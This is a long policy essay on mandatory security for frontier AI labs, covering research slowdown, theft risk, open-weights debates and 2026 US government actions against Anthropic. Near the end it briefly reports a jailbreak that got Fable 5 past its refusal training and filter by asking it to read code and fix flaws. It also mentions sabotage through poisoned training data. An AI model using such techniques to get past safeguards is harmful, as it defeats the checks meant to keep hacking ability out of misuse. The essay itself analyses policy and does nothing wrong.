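None of the main studies of lab security gives a percentage for lost research speed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect minimal operational burdens at security levels 1 and 2, noticeable constraints at level 3, and fundamental changes to how a lab works at levels 4 and 5. Thiergart said the extreme compartmentalisation typical of secret government programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs", but didn't quantify them. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed most about the measures likely to do the most harm to productivity, collaboration and culture, and their estimates of both the drawbacks and the benefits varied widely.

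*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimates how long it takes to build security, not how much security slows research. It accompanies AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, and draws partly on anonymous polls at AI security workshops. Dean guesses that a top-priority government effort could raise the protection of a lab's weights from SL3 to SL5 in about twelve months.

He also expects the leading American lab to cut the number of employees with broad access to its latest secrets from about 2,000 to 200 and then to around 100 during 2027. In his scenario, AI systems do much of the research by then. A lab that still relied on people would lose far more by shutting out nine tenths of them.

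Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, also used an illustrative slowdown of 10 per cent in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. The actual slowdown could be much lower for a lab that already works under tight controls, or much higher for one that tries to adopt SL5 quickly.

### The moral case against delay

Effective accelerationism began with a theory about physics and growth. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), Verdon, writing as Beff Jezos, and his co-author Bayeslord described life and civilisation as systems that grow by capturing energy and finding better uses for it. They called markets and technology, seen as a single process of adaptation, technocapital, and wanted people to trust and accelerate it rather than direct it from above.

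Marc Andreessen made the moral claim more directly in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023), which names both pseudonymous authors among its "patron saints". He argued that any slowing of AI will cost lives, and called deaths that a blocked AI could have prevented "a form of murder". Neither text discusses protecting model weights, so readers have to extend the argument to security themselves.

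If AI will one day prevent a million deaths a year, a security mandate that delays that day by 1.2 months would lead to about 100,000 deaths that AI could have prevented. That is a terrible loss, and supporters of a mandate can't dismiss it because the victims are hard to identify. But anyone who counts those deaths should also count the deaths that a stolen model might cause. If the mandate cuts the chance of theft by 30 percentage points, it saves lives overall when a theft would cause more than about 333,000 deaths on average.

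Patients may also face a shorter delay than the lab does. A new drug still needs clinical trials, and hospitals take time to adopt it. If a lack of frontier models isn't what is holding up a treatment, getting them 1.2 months later makes little difference.

The moral claim also gives accelerationists little reason to worry about China. A cure saves as many lives if a Chinese lab discovers it, so a theft that helped Chinese researchers could speed up the progress accelerationists want. A secret theft would give the model to one more government rather than to the public, so it may not serve Verdon's preference for dispersed control. Someone who mainly wants America to stay ahead has a much stronger reason to prevent theft.

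### Aschenbrenner and the American lead

Aschenbrenner wanted labs to adopt security that could stop foreign states, and he expected the most advanced work to end up in a government project. Verdon and Bayeslord had proposed nearly the opposite two years earlier. Their founding argument implies that his plan would concentrate control over AI and replace rapid experimentation by many companies with secrecy and official permission.

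Aschenbrenner conceded part of the accelerationist case, that a 10 per cent slowdown could hurt one lab in its competition with others. But he argued that the country would be better off doing research at 90 per cent of full speed and keeping the national advantage than going at full speed and having everything stolen.

Andreessen made the strategic case for speed in *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023), writing that the greatest risk of AI was that China would achieve global dominance in it instead of the United States and the West. He was discussing AI policy in general, but the same concern applies to any rule that slows American labs and not Chinese ones. Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a company that has investigated security at the labs, expressed a contrary view, calling it "an illusion" that taking time for safety and security would let China catch up (The Washington Times, 2024).

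Each side's case depends on how much it assumes strict security slows research and reduces the risk of theft. Suppose an American lab leads its Chinese rivals by six months, Dean's guess for 2025, and strict security slows the lab by 10 per cent for a year. Its lead shrinks by 1.2 months, to 4.8. If there is still a 10 per cent chance of a theft that erases the lead, the expected lead, averaged over both outcomes, is 90 per cent of 4.8 months, or about 4.3.

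Without strict security, the lab keeps its full six-month lead unless someone steals the model. A 28 per cent chance of theft reduces its expected lead to 4.3 months. Strict security therefore increases the expected lead only if the chance of theft without it is higher than 28 per cent.

In general, let L be the lead, d the months lost to security, p the chance of theft without strict security and q the chance with it. Security increases the expected lead if

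p > 1 − (1 − q)(1 − d/L)

The result is sensitive to the size of the lead and of the slowdown. The remaining chance of theft is 10 per cent throughout the table.

| Starting lead | Slowdown for one year | Expected lead with security | Security pays if the chance of theft without it exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3% | 5.1 months | 15% |
| 6 months | 10% | 4.3 months | 28% |
| 6 months | 25% | 2.7 months | 55% |
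| 3 months | 10% | 1.6 months | 46% |
| 12 months | 10% | 9.7 months | 19% |

The case for security is much weaker if it barely reduces the chance of theft. Suppose it lowers that chance only from 50 to 45 per cent. The expected lead is then 2.6 months with security and 3 months without it, so the lab would do better to accept the risk and keep its speed. Even perfect security wouldn't be worth a 1.2-month delay unless the chance of theft without it was above 20 per cent. This calculation therefore also depends heavily on whether any lab can keep out a determined state.

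Dean reports strong consensus in a workshop poll on whether a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030, and takes it as a sign that current security is far from good enough. But a high chance over several years can still be modest in any one year. If theft were 80 per cent likely within five years, with the same risk each year, the yearly chance would be 27.5 per cent, almost exactly the break-even point in the first example. So even if the security specialists are right, their opinion doesn't settle whether strict security is worth the slower research.

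The calculation also assumes that a theft wipes out the entire lead. If a theft set the lab back only three months, security would be worthwhile only when the chance of theft without it was above 50 per cent. A thief who gets one set of weights may not know how to train the next model. But the task force's main concern is a lab close to automating its own AI research. If a stolen model can do the work of the lab's researchers, the thief can use it to develop better models, and the lab might lose its lead permanently.

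Expected lead may also be the wrong measure. Suppose the United States needs at least three months' warning to prepare for some dangerous new capability. Strict security gives it a 90 per cent chance of keeping a 4.8-month lead, which is enough. Strict security would then be worth having if the chance of theft without it was above 10 per cent. But if the country needed five months, even security that prevented every theft would fail, because the delay alone reduces the lead to 4.8 months.

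### Military-grade protection

In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, published by the national security outlet War on the Rocks, Arnold (2025) argued that the government should treat leading AI labs more like private nuclear facilities or bioweapons laboratories than ordinary companies. He warned that China might overtake the United States through espionage or sabotage as well as its own research. To show how exposed the labs are, he cited a 2025 Gladstone AI report describing attacks that could paralyse a data centre for less than $20,000.

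He wanted stricter rules for more dangerous models. Low-risk models would stay unregulated. Developers of intermediate-risk models would have to publish information and test for safety, and the state would enforce secrecy for the models' weights and for new algorithms. The most dangerous models would need government-audited data centres, federal clearances for staff, and a classification system that treats the models and the methods for building them as state secrets. Officials would classify a model by what it can do, including how far it can plan and make decisions without people.

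The proposal would exempt most AI developers, but the labs it covered would face nearly every source of delay in the first table. Arnold wanted the government to share the cost as a "strategic co-investment". Public money could pay for buildings and guards, and perhaps for extra computing power to make up some lost time, but it wouldn't help researchers in separate compartments exchange ideas. Arnold didn't estimate how much slower these researchers would work.

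Supporters of such protection can reply that a lead is worth nothing once a rival has stolen it. In the calculation, this means setting the chance of theft without strict security at 100 per cent. Strict security then increases the expected lead however much it slows the lab, as long as it sometimes prevents theft and some of the lead survives the delay. Aschenbrenner's comparison between 90 per cent of full speed and having everything stolen seems decisive because theft is treated as certain. If the chance were 25 per cent instead, strict security would reduce the expected lead in the first example from 4.5 months to 4.3.

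### Catching up without theft

Accelerationists can answer that China may close the gap on its own, in which case security would protect a lead that is disappearing anyway. Dean noted in April 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek had brought openly available models closer to those of the leading American labs. Rivals can also hire a lab's employees, who may remember its most important ideas.

Suppose Chinese progress alone would cut the American lead from six months to two by the end of the year. A theft would then take away only two months, but security would still delay the American lab by 1.2 months. The expected lead with security would be about 0.7 months, so security would be worth the delay only if the chance of theft without it were above 64 per cent. If the lead were going to shrink to one month, security would put the American lab slightly behind.

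This assumes that only the American lab slows down. In Dean's scenario, China also separates its researchers and isolates its networks because it fears American cyberattacks. It reaches SL5 protection for its weights a few months before the United States does. If strict security slowed both sides equally, it wouldn't reduce the American lead, and even a small fall in the chance of theft would be worth having.

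Thiergart argued that the risk of sabotage makes security important even if China has caught up. When two countries are level, each has more to gain by damaging the other's models or training data, and the damage may be hard to detect. She thought that a country attacked just as AI began to automate AI research might never recover. The calculations above don't include that loss.

Preventing sabotage requires different protections from preventing theft. A limit on outgoing data makes it harder to copy weights, but doesn't stop an attacker from slipping harmful examples into the data a lab brings in. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* would require labs to screen that data, which would add to the delay. The task force admits that even the best available screening can't reliably stop sophisticated attackers.

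## The claim that secrecy fails and openness is safer

The money and research time that a mandate costs are wasted if spies get the models anyway. Some opponents think they will, and often run together three arguments that need different evidence:

- Foreign spies are already inside the labs, so little remains to protect.
- No security that a working lab could tolerate will stop a determined state.
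- Open-weight models have become so good that guarding closed ones is pointless, or even harmful, because technology gets safer when everyone can inspect it.

Even if spies are inside a lab today, the lab may still be able to keep them out next year. But perfect security would protect very little if anyone could download an equally good model.

### Andreessen's Manhattan Project post

The best-known statement that the labs are already penetrated is Marc Andreessen's post on X of 3 March 2024. It came out of a quarrel with Vinod Khosla, another venture investor, whose firm had put $50 million into OpenAI in 2019. Khosla had praised OpenAI after Elon Musk sued it, and Andreessen accused him of "lobbying to ban open source" (Confino, 2024, *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker*). Khosla replied by asking whether Andreessen would open source the Manhattan Project, the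 secret American programme that built the atomic bomb.

Andreessen's post took up the comparison "for discussion" and followed it to a conclusion:

1. AI in 2024 is like atomic technology in 1943, and the danger is that the Chinese Communist Party will get hold of American AI.
2. The labs should therefore have the Manhattan Project's protections, such as security clearances, constant surveillance of staff, hardened buildings and armed guards around the clock.
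3. OpenAI has "the security equivalent of swiss cheese". Chinese agents could simply bribe the cleaners to plug USB devices into laptops.
4. The government must therefore nationalise OpenAI immediately.

In context, this is better read as a reduction to absurdity, which accepts an opponent's premise to show that it leads somewhere unacceptable, than as a call for an extreme security mandate, which is how it reads alone. Andreessen wanted readers to reject nationalisation, and therefore the comparison to the bomb that leads to it. He confirmed this in a follow-up post: "Of course every part of this is absurd." He wrote that AI "isn't nukes, it's math", that companies of every size should be free to pursue it, and that the government shouldn't nationalise them. Hetzner (2024), in *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the ‘security equivalent of swiss cheese’*, also reports that Andreessen didn't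 want the government to intervene and was mocking OpenAI's turn to closed development.

The last step is the weak one. A government can require guards and vetting at a private company without owning it, as the United States does at nuclear power plants. Khosla took roughly this position in the same exchange, writing that national cyber protection should be "given and required" for all state-of-the-art AI. Andreessen's argument may be a problem for someone who wants full Manhattan Project secrecy, but it doesn't address a security mandate that requires much less.

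### If China already has everything

Andreessen also wrote in the post that China was getting "nightly downloads of all American AI research and code". He called this "my own assumption" and gave no evidence for it. He probably did believe theft was easy, since he had made the same point about cleaners and USB sticks in earnest five weeks before. Musk agreed that a state could easily steal OpenAI's intellectual property. But neither man showed that a state had done so, and none of the documented intrusions is a confirmed state theft of a leading closed model's weights.

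Chinese companies' behaviour is some evidence that China hasn't totally penetrated American AI labs. Anthropic has accused three Chinese labs of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Truth on the Market. In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the government had information that one of them, Moonshot AI, had built its Kimi K3 model by distilling Anthropic's Fable. A company that had a model's weights would have less need to collect the model's answers in bulk. This evidence can't rule out theft, because a Chinese intelligence agency might have stolen weights and not shared them.

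Even if Andreessen's assumption is true, it isn't a good reason to give up on security. Labs keep replacing their models, so protections that start working in June can protect a model that finishes training in July. The lab would first have to find and remove the intruders, which would make securing its models harder and more expensive.

The assumption that China downloads the labs' research every night is also hard to reconcile with the claim that labs need no mandate because self-interest makes them protect what they own. If the assumption is true, self-interest has failed to protect the research. An opponent of mandates can hold both views only by adding that no reasonable amount of further spending would help.

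### Horowitz and the secrets of the bomb

Ben Horowitz, Andreessen's partner, has argued that secrecy is futile. The bluntest version is in *Ben Horowitz* (2026), a16z's summary of a podcast episode. It states that keeping secrets "was always a delusion" because Google and OpenAI employ so many Chinese nationals, though it doesn't present the phrase as a quotation. Employing Chinese nationals isn't evidence that they pass anything on. The argument also applies better to ideas than to weights, because an engineer can remember a training method but not several terabytes of numbers.

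In The Innermost Loop's *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (2026), Horowitz criticised the idea that government might classify AI research as it had classified nuclear physics in the 1940s. He said the Russians got the bomb anyway, down to an exact copy of the trigger mechanism, so classification "didn't do anything positive". He called restricting knowledge "a very dangerous idea in general". He was talking about official secrecy over research, so readers have to extend his argument to apply it to a company guarding its own weights.

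Columbia Business School reported that Horowitz, in a talk at Columbia University, argued that adversaries are so good at surveillance that clamping down on AI research would only slow American innovation. He thought the United States should instead compete as "an open society" by keeping the technology open so that everybody can work on it.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, with help from spies. Secrecy failed to prevent a Soviet bomb, but it may have delayed one, because the Soviets might have finished sooner if the Americans had published their designs in 1945. The Soviets also had to build reactors and produce plutonium before they could use the stolen designs. Someone who steals a model's weights skips the equivalent stage and needs only enough chips to run the model.

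### Brundage on ideas and weights

Miles Brundage draws a different conclusion from the same history because he compares model weights to the weapons rather than to the knowledge of how to build them. He argues that terrorists would love to have a nuclear weapon, but governments guard theirs so well, even while keeping them ready for use, that trying to steal one is a worse option than trying to build one.

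In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage defines a "security doomer" as someone who thinks that labs can't protect AI systems from sophisticated states, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He calls this view reasonable and gives supporting examples. Chinese hackers stole millions of security clearance applications from the US government, and Israel and the United States sabotaged Iran's uranium plant at Natanz despite the serious precautions there.

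Brundage also concedes much of what Horowitz says about knowledge. He suspects that protecting a big fraction of the labs' algorithmic secrets would cost too much, because they leak so easily. But he thinks labs can protect the weights of their most capable models, because the files are so large that a lab can limit how fast they could leave a data centre, and because almost nobody needs to copy them. Customers and most researchers only need to send the model questions and receive its answers.

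He compares model weights to the private keys that secure internet commerce. Some of these keys would be worth billions of dollars to a thief, yet organisations routinely keep them secret while billions of people rely on them. Similarly, a lab could limit the kinds of data that pass through its data centre's cables, require several people to approve any transfer of weights, and prevent anyone from approaching the chips unobserved.

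The comparison is limited because a private key is tiny and can stay inside one small tamper-resistant device, whereas a frontier model runs on many chips that process queries all day. Brundage admits that confidential computing, which would protect weights in use, didn't yet work at the scale of a production model. He therefore argues that labs could secure their weights with more investment, not that they already have. Some of the experts RAND interviewed would disagree that more investment could achieve this.

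### Raising the cost of theft

Brundage's standard is that stealing a model should cost much more than re-creating it, which doesn't require perfect security. Suppose each serious attempt at theft costs a state $200 million and has a 50 per cent chance of success. The state would spend $400 million on average to get the weights. If better security cut the chance of success to 10 per cent, the average cost would rise to $2 billion. A state that could train a similar model for $1 billion would then do better to train its own, even though any single attempt at theft could still succeed.

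This standard gets harder to meet as models become more expensive. If training a similar model cost $5 billion, stealing one for $2 billion would again be cheaper. A state that can't buy enough advanced chips may be unable to train such a model at any price, and one that wants the model immediately may pay more to steal it than to train it. Brundage's standard therefore works better against a state with a strong AI industry than against one with no alternative to theft.

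Security that can't stop every state still helps if it makes theft more expensive, because fewer states can afford the attack and those that can may have to choose among targets. The Stuxnet operation, which sabotaged Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, reportedly cost around a billion dollars. A security rule that forced every thief to mount an operation on that scale would be worthwhile even if a few governments could still do it.

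### The gap between open and closed models

Some opponents of mandatory security argue that guarding a model's weights is pointless once anyone can download an equally good model. This argument depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones, and the gap has been shrinking.

In his newsletter *Import AI 465*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had found recent open models to be about as good at hacking tasks as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. On a set of 70 tests of narrow hacking skills, the open model GLM-5.2 performed most like Claude Opus 4.6, which was released 4.3 months before it. The gap was somewhat longer on tests that require many steps.

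Estimates for Kimi K3, which Moonshot unveiled in mid-July 2026, were similar. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz put it at least four months behind the closed frontier, with a median guess of six. He added that the months are "denser now", meaning that each one contains more progress. A shorter gap in time can therefore still be a large gap in capability.

These figures suggest that stolen weights are valuable for a limited time. Suppose a lab tests a new model privately for two months, and open models catch up six months after its release. A thief who takes the weights on the first day of testing can use them for eight months before an equivalent open model is available. A thief who takes them seven months later has only one month.

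The argument that security always fails in the end is much weaker when a theft matters most for a limited time, because security then doesn't have to hold forever to prevent most of the harm. Suppose the chance of theft is 10 per cent each month and better security cuts it to 3 per cent. Over two years, the chance of theft would fall from 92 per cent to about 52 per cent. But during the eight months when the theft matters most, it would fall from 57 per cent to 22 per cent.

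Securing a model is useful for longer if the lab withholds it from the public or if open models are slow to match its abilities. If open models caught up with closed ones, a mandate would have little left to protect. For now, some closed model is always ahead of the open ones, though which one changes every few months. A rule that follows the frontier, as the EU's code of practice does, fits this pattern better than one that requires a lab to guard every model indefinitely.

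Some of the catching up may also come from distillation, which means training a model on the answers of another, in this case a closed one. If Kratsios is right about Moonshot, access to Fable's answers helped it narrow the gap, and guarding Fable's weights wouldn't have prevented that. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who now works for OpenAI, doubted that distillation could explain K3's performance. Mowshowitz thought K3 was "somewhat distilled". Brundage argues that there is still reason to steal a model's weights, because a copy trained on its answers may be worse than the original.

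### Source code and weights

Andreessen also argued for openness itself, saying in an interview recorded on 30 January 2024 that it is "really hard to do security without open source" (Cowen, 2024, *Marc Andreessen on AI and Dynamism*). Companies used to hide their source code so that attackers couldn't find its flaws, but hiding the code leaves the flaws in place and gives anyone who steals it what he called a complete index of the problems. He argued that it is safer to publish the code, let many people look for flaws, and build it to stay secure even when attackers can read it.

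The view that openness is safer than secrecy is mainstream among security engineers. *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026), by two of a16z's policy staff, cites a Linux Foundation survey in which 78 per cent of business users said open source improves security. But the survey measured opinion about ordinary software, and the argument may not carry over to model weights, for several reasons.

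A programmer can read source code, find a mistake and correct it. Weights are billions or trillions of numbers that nobody can read this way. Outsiders who have them can test the model more thoroughly than customers can, and may discover dangerous behaviour that the developer missed. But correcting that behaviour means training the model further, and people who have already downloaded the old version can keep using it and remove its safeguards.

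More importantly, open source protects a system by making its workings public while something else stays secret. Anyone can read the software that encrypts a bank payment, but the bank doesn't publish its keys. If weights are like keys, as Brundage suggests, Andreessen's argument supports publishing the software that guards the weights, but not the weights themselves. Brundage proposes that governments and philanthropists fund open-source designs for letting people use a model without copying it.

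A separate argument is that open models help people defend themselves. Truth on the Market suggests that models running on people's own machines may be the only economical way to provide phishing detection and similar protection for billions of devices, because a $200-a-month subscription to a frontier model is too expensive. This is a good reason to have capable open models, but it doesn't justify letting China steal closed ones, because theft gives the model to the thief and not to the defenders.

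### The open-weights letter

Much of the technology industry defended open models in a public letter dated 24 July 2026, soon after news reports that the White House was again pressing for a ban on Chinese models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the letter that Friday. According to Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*, it launched with 25 companies, OpenAI and Google joined the next day, and the total passed 200 within about a week.

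The longer list of signatories in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) includes a16z, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and SpaceX, as well as security companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic isn't on the list. The following Monday, it published a statement opposing a ban on open weights but asking for chip export controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing before sufficiently capable models are released.

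The signatories argued that closed models aren't safe by default, because they can "be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". They thought relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure, and compared this with the old belief that secret source code is safer. They conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since a developer can't control them after release.

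None of this is an argument against requiring labs to guard the weights they don't release. If thieves can breach closed models, that is a reason to protect those models better. Google and OpenAI signed the letter while keeping the weights of their leading models secret, so they evidently see no contradiction between supporting open models and guarding closed ones. The letter opposed restrictions on open models and didn't discuss a security mandate for labs.

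### Ball and the International Center for Law and Economics

A week before the letter, Ball had started an argument among people who mostly favour markets. In a post of 17 July, reproduced by onusoz (2026), he called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they deter further investment in AI. He suspected that accelerationists liked them for being "effectively ungovernable". He wrote that a world dominated by open models would probably lead to "full AI communism", in which the state provides AI as public infrastructure. Ball nevertheless saw no need to ban open models. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* notes that he personally supports them but works for a company that competes with them.

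Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law and Economics replied in Truth on the Market on 23 July that private firms and volunteers already supply open-source software without the state taking over. He also argued that free software often moves profits elsewhere instead of destroying them. Linux, for example, copied many functions of Windows but became the basis of Android and much of the cloud computing business. A ban on open models would mainly protect a few American companies from competition.

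The dispute affects the case for a security mandate. If Ball is right that free models reduce what labs can earn, labs have less to lose from theft and less reason to pay for security themselves. If Stout is right, the best closed models will stay valuable, so theft will remain worth preventing.

Stout also wants stronger security at the labs. He argues that a lab is best placed to notice when someone is extracting its model's abilities through fraudulent accounts, and that restricting open rivals would shield it from the consequences of its own weak security. He advises policymakers to "secure the door before banning the key". But he expects stronger labs and better monitoring to "move faster than legislation", so he agrees with supporters of a mandate that lab security is too weak but disagrees with their remedy.

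### Guarding weights and publishing them

A duty to prevent theft need not stop a developer from publishing its own model, because theft is a transfer the developer hasn't authorised. SB 53's security clause, for example, covers only unreleased weights. Developers of open models also have secrets to protect until they publish. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 well over a week before it published the weights, and a thief could have taken or altered them in the meantime.

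A security mandate might even encourage labs to publish their models. A lab that earns little from an old model could avoid the cost of guarding it by releasing it openly. That would be harmless if equally capable open models already existed, but it would be a strange result if the model was still more capable than any open one.

Critics expect security rules to restrict publishing partly because of how legislators have written them. Ramaswamy and Perault, discussing AI regulation in general, warn against "bans in disguise", rules that don't forbid publication but that open developers can't obey. They cite SB 1047, whose security clause required protections against misuse and unsafe modification as well as unauthorised access. A closed lab can try to comply by controlling who uses its model, but a developer has far less control if anyone can download and modify the weights. A narrower clause,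 covering only theft and tampering before release, would avoid this problem.

Advocates of open models have another concern that careful drafting can't remove. If a legislature decides that a model is too dangerous for China to steal, it will be hard to explain why the developer may publish an equally capable model for China to download, since the danger to outsiders is much the same. A rule meant only to protect a company's property doesn't raise this problem, but supporters of a mandate mostly appeal to national security.

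Some advocates of mandatory security accept that it would prevent the open release of some models. Khosla called for required protection and, in the same exchange, opposed open-sourcing the most advanced AI. Under Arnold's proposal, the state would enforce secrecy for the weights of intermediate-risk models, so their developers would have no right to publish them.

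## Security powers as a means of state control

Critics fear that officials would also use the powers Arnold proposes to reward obedient labs, punish difficult ones and influence what the labs' models may do. Accelerationists express this worry only in general terms. Libertarian policy analysts developed it in more detail in 2026, when the US government took one company's best models off the market.

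Critics sometimes call government control of AI labs "capture", a word also used for nearly the opposite problem, regulatory capture, in which firms steer their regulator. David Sacks, a venture investor who was the White House's AI adviser until March 2026, meant regulatory capture when he accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", a remark quoted by the law firm Jones Walker. A remedy for one problem may not address the other. Keeping lobbyists away from an agency, for example, doesn't stop a president from seeking a favour from a lab. Both problems can occur together if a few firms accept direction from the government in return for protection from competitors.

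### How a security power becomes leverage

The argument for state control as a danger has four steps:

1. Congress or the president gives an agency power over labs for a security reason.
2. The agency's standard is vague or secret, so outsiders can't tell whether a lab has met it.
3. The lab needs the agency's approval to sell a model, employ a researcher or open a data centre.
4. Officials delay approval for a lab that has criticised the government, or hurry it along for one that has been helpful, and cite security either way.

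Officials may be able to influence a lab without ever carrying out a threat. Suppose a lab earns $20 billion a year from its newest models and an agency can suspend them for three weeks before a court intervenes. A suspension would cost the lab about $1.15 billion in sales. If refusing an official's request raises the chance of suspension by ten percentage points, the lab is better off granting any request that costs less than about $115 million. If a court could lift an unjustified suspension within three days, that figure would fall to about $16 million. A right of appeal therefore protects a lab much better if the appeal is quick.

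The danger also depends on the form of the mandate.

| Form of mandate | What officials can impose or withhold | Hold over the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to publish, as in SB 53 | A court penalty of up to $1 million per violation | Very small |
| Audited standard with fines | A clean audit | Moderate, if a court can review the finding |
| Terms for government customers | Federal contracts | Depends on the lab's sales to government |
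| Clearances for staff | Permission to employ particular people | Large for a lab with many foreign researchers |
| Licence, or power to suspend operations | Permission to operate | Very large |

The objection is thus strong against Arnold's plan, which includes federal clearances, but weak against SB 53. It also gets stronger as the required level of protection rises, because a lab that relies on national security agencies for help in reaching SL5 has reason to keep them happy.

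### Andreessen's account of the 2024 meetings

Marc Andreessen has given the best-known account of American officials planning such control. He met members of the Biden administration in May 2024 to discuss the future of technology. That December he told the journalist Bari Weiss that the meetings were "absolutely horrifying" and had played a key part in his decision to endorse Donald Trump, according to TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024). MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign group, quotes him as saying that officials told him AI would be "a game of two or three big companies working closely with the government".

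Andreessen put it more strongly on Joe Rogan's podcast, describing the plan as "full government control" of a small number of large companies, in an extract Grabien published as *Marc Andreessen on How the Biden Administration Wanted To Control AI*. The Washington Examiner's *Why this tech billionaire left a White House meeting last spring* adds that, by his account, officials told him not even to start startups because they would not allow new companies to succeed.

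Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, disputed the story. TechCrunch reported him saying that he had been in a room with the administration and other companies, but "never anything like that". He may not have attended the same meetings, and his company would presumably have been one of the two or three that the alleged plan protected. Biden officials gave their own version in September 2026, more than two years after the meetings, according to a notice in *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger* (Dotan, Weber and colleagues, 2026), an issue of the venture capital newsletter Newcomer.

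Ben Horowitz had described the administration's thinking more mildly in July 2024, when he and Andreessen explained their support for Trump on their own podcast. He complained that people in the White House thought they knew "that only a few companies will be able to field big models". Horowitz was describing a forecast about the market, whereas Andreessen later described a plan to create such a market and control it. Either account could have come from hearing an official predict that only two or three companies could afford frontier models and add that government would work closely with them.

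The quoted remarks relate indirectly to a security mandate, since none of them is about protecting models from theft. A law requiring protection that only a few companies could afford, and only with the help of intelligence agencies, could produce roughly the arrangement Andreessen described, even if nobody planned it.

### The Pentagon dispute

Trump's second administration promised to free AI companies from regulation, but it has used security powers against one of them more aggressively than any previous government. During a contract dispute in early 2026, Anthropic sought assurance that the Pentagon would not use its models in fully autonomous weapons or to surveil Americans. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth insisted that the Pentagon be free to use them for any purpose it considered lawful. In February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth moved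 to declare the company a supply chain risk. Newsmax's *White House, Anthropic Discuss Risks of AI* (2026) called the designation unprecedented against an American company.

This is strong evidence for the critics, because officials applied a security label to a lab in a dispute over what its models may do. Anthropic won some protection in March, when a federal judge, Rita Lin, blocked enforcement of Trump's order to the agencies. But six months later the company was still fighting the Pentagon's blacklisting in another court, according to NDTV Profit's *Trump Advisers Meet With Anthropic Executive Over AI Safety*.

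### The June 2026 executive order

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, and the model's hacking ability alarmed parts of the administration. On 30 April officials blocked an expansion of Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which let selected companies use the model to repair their own software. They also drafted an executive order inviting developers to give the government access to their most capable models 90 days before release.

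Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, but the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some company executives were already flying to Washington. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) report in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that Sacks had phoned the president that morning. He reportedly passed on industry fears that a voluntary review would become licensing in practice, slow American labs and give China the lead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles then persuaded Trump to sign a slimmed-down version, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*.

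Trump signed it on 2 June. The signed text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), shortened the access period to "up to 30 days" but otherwise changed little. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, described it as nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on 22 May.

The shorter review period, 30 days rather than 90, mattered to the labs. R&D World (2026) cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading lab's frontier releases at 49 days in 2026. At that rate, a lab would have had two models in a 90-day review at once much of the time. A 30-day review would fit between releases, and might cause little delay if the lab ran its own final tests during it.

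Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Developers can then give the government access and help it choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early. Under Section 3(c), none of this authorizes mandatory licensing or approval before release.

The order contains no security mandate for labs. It declares a policy of protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but doesn't require a developer to protect its weights. It mentions cybersecurity and insider risk in connection with labs only as conditions on the government's access to their models.

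Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) argues that even a voluntary process could give officials power over the market. The standard is secret, and nobody has defined a trusted partner. The 30 days run until the developer shares the model with those partners, not until it releases the model to the public, so access could stay limited to them indefinitely. Just Security expects leading labs to welcome this because the government would be helping them keep out competitors, so in this account state control and regulatory capture reinforce each other. It notes that the law firm A&O Shearman quickly advised companies to approach the agencies and position themselves for selection.

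Jones Walker saw a different weakness. It thought the review had the appearance of oversight but lacked the power to say no.

### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used export controls rather than the order to restrict access to two Anthropic models. A directive that Anthropic received at 5:21 p.m. required it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public about a week earlier, while Mythos 5 was available only to selected users. The two models share a base, but Anthropic had trained Fable 5 to refuse harmful hacking requests and put a separate filter in front of it to catch them.

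Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers because it could not otherwise be sure of complying. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the national security concern. The company understood that somebody had shown officials a "jailbreak", a way round Fable's safeguards. This amounted to asking the model to read particular code and fix its flaws. Officials had given Anthropic only verbal evidence. The company said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

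The technique came from Amazon, which hosts Anthropic's models and had been testing the filter. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, organised a letter from cybersecurity leaders asking Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross to reverse the decision. He told Hendrix (2026) in an interview, *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, that there was no evidence Amazon had got Fable to do anything that Anthropic's older Opus models, GPT-5.5 or Chinese models could not do.

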